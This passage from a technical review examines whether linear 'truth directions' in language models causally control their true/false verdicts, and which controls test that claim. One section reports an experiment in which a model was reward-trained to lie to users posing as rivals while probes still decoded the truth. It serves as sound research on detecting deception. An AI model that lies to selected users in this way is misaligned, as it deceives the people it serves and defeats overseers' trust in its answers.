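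| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The reversal seems to be temporary. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the direction switched back and forth as the model alternated between sides. A story about a conscious language model, clearly presented as science fiction, had much less effect than the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

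Activations at the answer word come too late to affect that answer, so to test an intervention, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction at the token just before it. This direction predicts whether the answer to the question is Yes or No. They again fitted it on general questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt.

Adding this direction in an otherwise empty prompt pushed the model towards Yes on questions about chakras, but adding it after the chakras conversation pushed the model towards No. On questions about consciousness, the effect had the same sign before and after the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a chart, so the change of sign is the reliable finding.

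The model's accuracy in each conversation may explain the difference. After the chakras conversation, the model got every chakra question wrong, though random answers would have been right about half the time. It behaved as if its role required the opposite of the true answer. If the direction represents "the true answer is Yes", adding it should make the model answer No in that role. After the consciousness conversation, the model got 36.4% of the questions right, so it wasn't simply inverting its answers. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and two conversations are too few to establish it. One test would be to add the direction in the opposite-day prompt, where accuracy on general questions was 11.8%, and see whether the effect reverses there too.

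The steering result also doesn't show that the first direction, fitted at the answer word, affects behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, since representations before and after an answer may serve different functions. The second direction is closely tied to the word "Yes", so steering with it tests truth less directly than adding a vector at the end of a statement.

### A truth value that is decodable but hard to move

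In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu reports a case where steering had almost no effect in either direction. The experiment used a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every trial with a rival and told the truth on at least 99.8% of trials with an ally.

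A probe trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials predicted the true bit on new rival trials with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 4 to the last layer. But adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

Jayabahu acknowledges a floor effect. The model initially answered 0% of rival trials truthfully, and that rate can't fall, so the measure could not detect a push that made the model lie more confidently. Like a flip rate, it would also miss any shift that left the false letter more probable than the true one.

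The share of truthful answers started at zero, but it could still rise. If the model used this direction to find the bit and then reported the opposite, a push towards 0 when the bit is 1 should make it mistake the bit for 0. In trying to lie, it would then answer 1, which is the truth. A push towards 1 when the bit is 0 should likewise produce a truthful answer. Jayabahu tried pushes in both directions, and only those two answers became truthful.

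Other versions of the game start well away from the floor. In these, the prompt doesn't state the bit, and the model has to work it out by comparing two quantities. Gemma began with 24.0% truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1 and 70.0% when it was 0. The direction from mixed trials changed these rates by at most 1.9 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-14B, which started at 60.9% and 14.5%, the changes were at most 4.1 points and had no consistent sign. (The records don't settle which trained version of Gemma this was, so the comparison with the main experiment is not a clean one.)

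Copying may explain part of the result, because when the prompt states the bit, a probe can detect a leftover copy that the later layers don't use. But the effect was also weak when the model had to infer the bit. In one Gemma experiment of that kind, the mixed probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This delay suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had computed.

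The direction does change answers in some settings. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, adding the direction at layer 24 controlled every answer when the added vector was at least 0.92 times as long as a typical activation. A reward-trained Qwen model answered truthfully on 56.9% of rival trials with the bit 1 when the added vector was 2.18 times as long as a typical activation. These additions are very large and may work by overwhelming the activation. The null result applies only to particular combinations of model, layer and strength.

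The direction trained only on ally trials usually moved answers more, although it was the worse detector of truth. On rival trials in the main Gemma experiment, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, so it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. Among allies, the true bit and the answer that the model should give are always the same, and this direction could represent either. Jayabahu compared the two directions at five depths in the instructed Gemma model:

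| Layer | Cosine between the two directions | Which direction moved answers more |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | Neither |
| 16 | 0.986 | Neither |
| 24 | 0.773 | Ally direction |
| 32 | 0.603 | Ally direction |
| 40 | 0.540 | Neither, both had almost no effect |

In the first two rows, the directions are nearly identical, so their effects could hardly differ. Once the directions diverge, the one that may represent the answer the model is about to give has more influence. By layer 40 of 42, few layers remain to act on either direction, although Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the result there.

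Removing the mixed direction didn't change the model's behaviour, but a newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly from what was left of the activation. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the bit. In a related experiment, replacing the whole activation with one from another trial flipped every answer, but a full swap doesn't show which part of the activation controls the answer.

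### How context determines the effect of a push

All three sets of results fit a simple approximation. Let $f_c(x)$ be the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, as a function of the activation $x$ in context $c$. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $\theta$,

$$f_c(x + \alpha\theta) - f_c(x) \approx \alpha\; g_c(x) \cdot \theta$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the gradient of $f_c$, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each entry of the activation. A probe's accuracy provides no information about $g_c$, which depends on the later layers and on everything else in the prompt. The product $g_c(x) \cdot \theta$ can be positive in an empty prompt, negative after a conversation about chakras, and close to zero in a model that has learned to lie to rivals.

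An effect whose sign varies with context is not in itself evidence against a truth direction. In the premise experiment, the same push has to lower the score for December and raise it for June. A model that used a truth direction to lie should also respond in the opposite way from an honest one. The effect should change in the way the meaning of the text would lead us to expect, so experimenters need to work out the expected sign for each context before they add the vector. By that standard, the premise experiment modestly supports the idea that models use truth directions, while Jayabahu's main result counts against it for one direction in one model. The reversal after the chakras conversation could count for or against the idea, depending on whether the model's role inverts its answers.

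Context dependence also limits how far an NIE or a flip rate generalizes. Marks and Tegmark's figures come from one fixed set of solved examples. Adarsh and colleagues switched most answers when the prompt included a paragraph of context, but they estimated their vectors from prompts of the same kind. Estimating a new vector for every context can change what the vector represents. When Jayabahu retrained an ally probe for each of 14 rewordings of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained only once, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14 rewordings. For the rewording where the two disagreed most, both probes were 100% accurate on ally trials, so testing them on those trials would not have shown which one still tracked the truth.

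## Other explanations of a flipped verdict, and the controls that test them

If an intervention flips a verdict, the activations it changed affect the answer, but the change may have nothing to do with truth. The added vector might make the statement look more probable, make the model more likely to output the word TRUE, or disrupt the model so badly that its answers become arbitrary. Even a vector that represents truth could flip the verdict through computations that never happen when the model reads ordinary text. Experiments can distinguish these explanations because they predict different results, but researchers have run some of the most useful experiments only on directions other than truth directions.

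### Plausible text

True statements are usually more probable as text than false ones. After "The city of Paris is in", a language model gives "France" a much higher probability than "Peru", so a direction estimated from such statements might only separate probable text from improbable text. Marks and Tegmark built their "likely" dataset to check this. It has 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens, which LLaMA-13B wrote without a prompt. Each text ends with either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. The labels are based on the probability of that last token and are unrelated to truth, so the difference of means points from improbable text to probable text.

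Adding this vector while the model judged Spanish translations worked surprisingly well. These are the NIEs:

| Method | LLaMA-2-13B, false→true | LLaMA-2-13B, true→false | LLaMA-2-70B, false→true | LLaMA-2-70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Marks and Tegmark describe the "likely" vector as weaker than the truth directions, which is mostly right. But in the 13B model, its difference-of-means version scores higher than the one from both number datasets on both interventions, and in the 70B model it scores 0.68, compared with 0.58 for cities alone.

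The vectors differ more clearly in the sum of their two NIEs. For the "likely" vector, the sum is 1.24 in the 13B model and 0.95 in the 70B model, well below the 1.82 and 1.76 for the vector from cities and neg_cities together. Erasing the difference between true and false statements would alone give a sum of 1, so in the 70B model the "likely" vector may have done little more than that, while leaving all the verdicts somewhat on the TRUE side.

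Marks and Tegmark suggest that the vector works because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the test data. On sp_en_trans, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it is 0.95. This explains why a probe trained on "likely" can classify these statements, but it is less clear that it explains the flips, and Marks and Tegmark list the strength of these interventions as an open question. The vector's length may have contributed. Their scaling rule sets it by the distance between likely and unlikely texts, and if that distance is large, the vector can move an activation far along the truth direction even if it mostly points elsewhere.

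Plausibility is a poor explanation for the effect of the vector from cities and neg_cities. In a dataset that is half true, a correlation of $r$ between truth and log-probability means that the average log-probability of true statements is $2r$ standard deviations above that of false ones. The correlation is 0.85 for cities and −0.63 for neg_cities, so the differences are +1.70 and −1.26 standard deviations. If the standard deviations are similar, the difference across both datasets combined is only +0.22, about an eighth of the difference in cities alone. Adding neg_cities should therefore remove most of the plausibility from the vector, but all four NIEs went up when it was added.

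Classification results also support this. Probes trained on the "likely" dataset did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones, so the models must represent something about truth besides plausibility.

Negated translations would be the sharpest test of the interventions because the correlation between truth and plausibility there is −0.89. For example, "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true, but few people would write it. On such statements, adding a truth vector should still turn FALSE into TRUE, whereas adding a plausibility vector should, if the model accounts for the "not", push the verdict towards FALSE. Marks and Tegmark report NIEs only for affirmative translations, where both vectors should push the verdict the same way.

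### A preference for the word TRUE

The test with negated statements cannot rule out a vector that simply raises the probability of the word TRUE, because such a vector would favour TRUE after any statement.

Such a vector could also have high NIEs in both directions, and its effects can look selective. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) added a fixed bonus of 2 to the score of the target answer on logic problems. In a Qwen3.6 model, this flipped 75.0% of the examples from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable" and 78.3% from "valid" to "invalid", without damaging any answers in the other class. If the score is the logarithm of a probability, the bonus multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4, which flips every verdict where the other answer had less than 88% of the two answers' combined probability. The lack of damage is expected, because a bonus for "satisfiable" can't change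 an answer that is already "satisfiable".

Reversing the labels would expose a preference for the word. Suppose the solved examples in the prompt teach the model to write FALSE after a true statement and TRUE after a false one. The explanations then predict different answers when one adds the vector to a false statement:

| What the vector favours | Affirmative statement | Negated statement | Affirmative statement, labels reversed |
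|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE, which now means true |
| Plausibility | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE, which now means true |
| The word TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE, which now means false |

Marks and Tegmark's interventions all belong to the first column, where the predictions are the same. Models may handle the reversed labels poorly, and if the gap between true and false statements is small before any intervention, the NIE would be hard to interpret. Arbitrary letters would probably work better, with X for true and Y for false in half the prompts and the opposite in the rest.

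*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* used labels of this kind to test a different intervention, learned prefixes, which are sequences of vectors trained to change the model's answer when placed before the prompt. The paper randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two answers for each example. The prefixes still worked, so they weren't just making the model favour one letter. However, they could have made it favour one answer, such as "satisfiable", regardless of the problem. Similarly, the random letter codes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* rule out a preference for a letter but not for the bit 1.

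*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applied similar controls to probes. It asked models to judge answers with the labels X and Y, counterbalanced what the two letters meant, and adjusted the probes' scores for how probable and how long each answer was. After this adjustment, the difference it measured stayed above zero in all 16 comparisons. This is reassuring about what probes can detect, but the controls don't involve changing a verdict.

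A bias towards the meaning "true" is harder to rule out than a bias towards a particular word. One could put two unrelated statements in the prompt, add the vector at the end of the first, and ask about the second. A general bias towards "true" should affect both verdicts, whereas a change in how the model represents the first statement should mainly affect the verdict on that statement.

Unrelated questions can also serve as a control. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether models notice when a concept vector is added to their activations. A model that says yes might just have become more likely to say yes to any question. The control was to add the vectors while asking factual questions whose answer is no. Qwen and Llama models rarely switched to yes. Llama's one exception was "Do snakes have eyelids?", which it answered yes 11.2% of the time. But the models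 said yes far more often to absurd questions that were more closely related to the experiment. A truth vector would therefore need controls that closely resemble the verdict prompt, such as asking whether the statement mentions a river.

The position of the intervention also matters. A vector taken from the end of bare statements, like Marks and Tegmark's, is less likely to represent the answer word. A control experiment by Poulis and colleagues supports using bare statements. Prompts with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the word "Answer" after it gave directions nearly perpendicular to those from bare statements. When they left out "Answer" but kept the question, the direction lined up closely with the one from bare statements.

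The large angle therefore seems to come from the cue to answer, and the question alone isn't enough to produce it. A direction taken where the model is about to respond can differ a lot from one taken at the end of the statement, even if both classify statements well. This may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark's vector worked inside a prompt that asks for verdicts, since they added it before the cue.

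### Random vectors and shuffled labels

Any large enough change to the activations will alter some answers. The sums of the NIEs show that Marks and Tegmark's vectors did more than scramble the verdicts, but not how much of each individual effect came from merely disturbing the activations. Researchers usually measure that by adding a random vector of the same length.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso used random vectors as a control for an answer direction. This direction was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers, taken just before the model writes out its reasoning. They used four tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For each test question, they drew a new random vector, perpendicular to the answer direction and of the same length, and added it at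 every token the model generated.

As the strength increased, the random vectors flipped more answers, up to about 50%, the rate that random guessing would produce. In every model except GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the answer direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did on every task. In GPT-OSS 20B, the answer direction had a negligible effect, even on a task where it predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9.

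These rates cover only answers that the researchers could parse, and unparseable answers became more common at high intervention strengths. The researchers also sampled the models' text with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed without any intervention.

Adding random vectors as a control doesn't test whether the direction acts directly on the answer word. Cox and colleagues assigned the letters A and B to the options at random, so a preference for one letter can't explain the effect. But they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from directly biasing that choice.

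Cox and colleagues find some reassurance in the reasoning that the models wrote. In one example, adding the "yes" direction made the model claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer. A simple preference for an answer wouldn't obviously make a model invent a premise, and a badly disturbed model probably wouldn't invent such a convenient one. However, coherent inventions like this were in the minority. They had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning behind the wrong answers. In a random sample of 200, it had classified 47 as having false premises that support the conclusion and 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, which looks more like disturbance.

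A random vector can also push the answers in a particular direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), an OLMo model produced 2,400 outputs with and without steering, and the experimenters measured how often these fell into a category called SOCIAL. At one strength, a random vector lowered the rate by 6.6 percentage points. The size of the effects along the probe's direction therefore depends on the baseline:

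| Comparison | Push towards SOCIAL | Push away from SOCIAL |
|---|---|---|
| With the random vector | +23.7 points | −17.8 points |
| With no steering | About +17.1 points | About −24.4 points |

The second row subtracts 6.6 from each figure in the first. The push away from SOCIAL looks like the stronger one until the random vector is taken into account, which reverses the order. The difference between false→true and true→false might likewise come partly from a shift towards FALSE that any vector would cause. The "likely" vector is a reason to doubt this, since its difference of means worked better for false→true in both models. If there is a shared shift, its sign seems to depend on the vector. The OLMo experiment used only one random direction, which, as the paper points out, can't represent all the others.

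Shuffling the labels gives a more demanding control than drawing a random vector. One assigns the labels "true" and "false" to the training statements at random, computes the difference of means as usual, and adds the result. If each class has $n$ statements and the activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of this difference is about

$$\frac{2}{n}\,\Sigma$$

The shuffled vector therefore tends to point along directions in which the activations vary a lot. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the activations hardly vary along most random directions, and the model may be insensitive to those directions. The shuffled vector is also very short. With the 748 true and 748 false statements in cities, its typical length is only $\sqrt{2/748}$, or about 5%, of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. One has to lengthen it to match $\theta$, because otherwise the push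 will be too weak to have an effect.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) ran both controls on a direction related to accepting wrong claims from authoritative sources. Random vectors changed the results by at most 1 to 2 percentage points. A direction fitted on shuffled labels classified at chance, and the flip rate returned to its baseline. A third control replaced the wrong claim with a plain factual restatement of the same length, and the direction fitted on these prompts flipped between 0% and 2.9% of answers, depending on the model. These results are much cleaner than those of Cox and colleagues, so the effect of a random vector evidently depends on the model, the strength of the intervention and the number of tokens changed. Running the same controls on a truth direction would take little compute.

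### Correct words against random words

Another approach tests which fact the model states instead of asking it for a verdict. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, splits a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" just before the word that makes it true or false. It then changes the activation at the last token of "The city of Riga is in" and measures the log-probability of two continuations, the correct one and a random one with the same number of tokens. The correct word differs from statement to statement, so a preference for TRUE or Yes can't produce the effect.

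A push might still raise or lower the probability of both continuations. To remove such a shared effect, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a difference in differences. In this example with made-up numbers, each entry is a change in log-probability:

| Continuation | Push towards true | Push towards false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Latvia" | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Random token | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

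The effect specific to the correct word is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They call this quantity $\beta_3$ and divide it by the residual standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the fitted model to get the normalized interaction effect, $|\beta_3/\hat\sigma|$. They scale the push for each probe by the spread of that probe's scores.

They tested four kinds of direction in 16 models, with datasets about cities, medicines and word meanings. At the strongest dose, the average effect was 0.439 for their own method, sAwMIL, which learns from all the tokens in a statement and allows for statements that are neither true nor false. It was 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues and 0.155 for the difference of means, the weakest of the four.

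That ranking is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Marks and Tegmark's results. An important difference between the tasks is that the push here comes before the statement is complete, when there is no truth value to change yet. This difference can't fully explain the ranking, since it applies equally to the method of Bürger and colleagues, which did well. The layers also differed between methods, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose them for each method from those where its probe classified best.

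Two features of the test limit what it can establish about truth. It takes the absolute value, which discards the sign, so a direction that makes correct words *less* probable when one pushes towards "true" scores as highly as one that makes them more probable. It also compares the correct word with a random one. A vector that only made likely words more likely would raise the probability of "Latvia" and lower that of a random token, without representing truth. A wrong answer of the same type, such as "Estonia", would be a better comparison. Ying and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found much smaller effects, though with a different intervention.

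Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compare the direction for "true" with the direction for "false". Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1, but the measured cosines are less negative, especially for sAwMIL. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of a single axis. If so, subtracting a "true" vector isn't the same as adding a "false" one, and the two interventions could flip different verdicts.

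Their three-way labels could produce this result even in a model with a single truth axis. The "neither" statements contain invented names, such as a city called Staakess, so they probably differ from the others in how familiar the names are. Suppose activations have one coordinate for truth and one for familiarity, with averages of (1, 1) for true statements, (−1, 1) for false ones and (0, −1) for neither. A direction for "true" has to separate true statements from both other groups, and the difference of means gives

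$$(1, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(-1, 1) + (0, -1)] = (1.5,\ 1)$$

The same calculation for "false" gives (−1.5, 1). The cosine between the two directions is about −0.38, although truth lies along a single axis by construction. Both directions point towards familiar names, and this shared component makes them less opposed. Comparing the "true" and "false" directions using only statements with real names would avoid this problem.

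### Right answers by an abnormal route

Even if a vector behaves as a truth direction should, the model might reach the new verdict by an unusual route. An intervention can create an activation that no ordinary text produces, and this may switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues built an example of this, though other researchers disputed how often it happens in practice. In an ordinary model, it is hard to tell when this happens because nobody knows which route is normal.

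Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting abnormal routes themselves. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and two simple tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun and choosing "he" or "she" to match a person. In the simplest version, they added new units to a later layer, each of which computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u \cdot x - b)$$

Here $x$ is the input to that layer, $u$ is a direction, and $b$ is slightly larger than the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on the test prompts. The unit outputs exactly zero on those prompts, so the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes $x$ further than usual along $u$ switches the unit on, and the unit then changes the answer. Liu and Chen tested whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units by turning them off and checking whether the answer changed back.

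Measuring how far the altered activation lies from normal ones did not detect such cases. On the pronoun task, two such measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for picking out the successes that went through a planted route. Values below 0.5 mean that those activations were typically closer to normal than the activations behind genuine successes. One possible reason is that a planted unit lets a small push change the decision, whereas a genuine flip often needs a larger one. Keeping a truth vector short therefore does not rule out this problem.

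Liu and Chen had more success with the later layers. They first record the range of values that each unit in the later MLPs takes in normal runs with a given answer. They then repeat the intervention while keeping every unit within its range, and measure how much the new answer's lead shrinks as a fraction of the typical lead in normal runs. For example, if the intervention gives the new answer a lead of 4 in log-probability, the restriction reduces that lead to 1, and the typical lead is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

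This test identified the abnormal successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units left their normal range. It did much worse when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was abnormal, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version raised the AUROC to 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases but still failed on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

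How a researcher finds the direction makes a large difference. Liu and Chen trained directions to change the answer in models with planted routes. In the versions where individual units left their normal range, 81–100% of the successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those routes. This is another reason to be careful with directions optimised to flip an answer, such as the cones of Yu and colleagues.

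Results from unmodified models are more encouraging for differences of means. Liu and Chen added up to five times the difference between two class means, which is similar to adding a truth direction. When they restricted the later units, at most 0.2% of the successful interventions lost more than a typical normal margin. However, in models with planted routes, their check detected at most 2.6% of the abnormal successes where only the combination of units was abnormal, compared with 80–94% of those where individual units left their range.

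Truth directions may also be a harder case than these tasks. Marks and Tegmark added their vector at several layers in a row, which can add up to more than five times the difference of means. They also added it at the end of the statement, so its effect has to reach the final token through attention. The test restricts only the MLP units at the final token, so it could miss an abnormal route through attention. Still, one could apply it to verdicts by recording the ranges of the later units' activations while the model judges ordinary true statements, then keeping the units within those ranges while adding θ to a false statement. If the verdict still flipped to TRUE, that would be better evidence of a normal route than the flip alone.

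A claim about how the model normally judges truth depends on whether the vector changes the answer through the model's usual mechanism. Someone who only wants to control the answer may not care how the vector works.

### Truth and common belief

The true statements are also widely believed, so a vector that flips a verdict could represent either truth or common belief, and controls on the intervention can't distinguish the two. Marks and Tegmark name "verifiable" as another property that can't be separated from truth using their statements.

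Separating truth from common belief requires statements on which the two differ, just as negation separates truth from plausibility. For example, "Bats are blind" is false, but many people believe it. With enough such statements, one could compute the difference of means between true and false statements twice, once where most people are right and once where most people are wrong. Averaging the two results should largely cancel any component for common belief.

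Flipping the verdict could also test whether a vector represents truth or common belief. One could ask the model whether "Bats are blind" is true and, separately, whether most people believe it, then add or subtract the vector under each question. Adding a truth vector should change the first answer from FALSE to TRUE. Subtracting a common-belief vector should affect the second answer more than the first.

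It is hard to find misconceptions that the model doesn't share. If it has learned from its training text that bats are blind, the label "false" is correct but doesn't match what the model represents. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* makes a related point about obscure facts. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no information either way, so a flipped verdict on it would mean little.

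Even a good set of misconceptions would separate truth only from popular belief. The labels come from experts and reference works, so a direction that fits them could represent what educated people believe, another alternative that Marks and Tegmark leave open. Distinguishing educated belief from truth would require statements that experts get wrong, and nobody can reliably label those until the experts change their minds.
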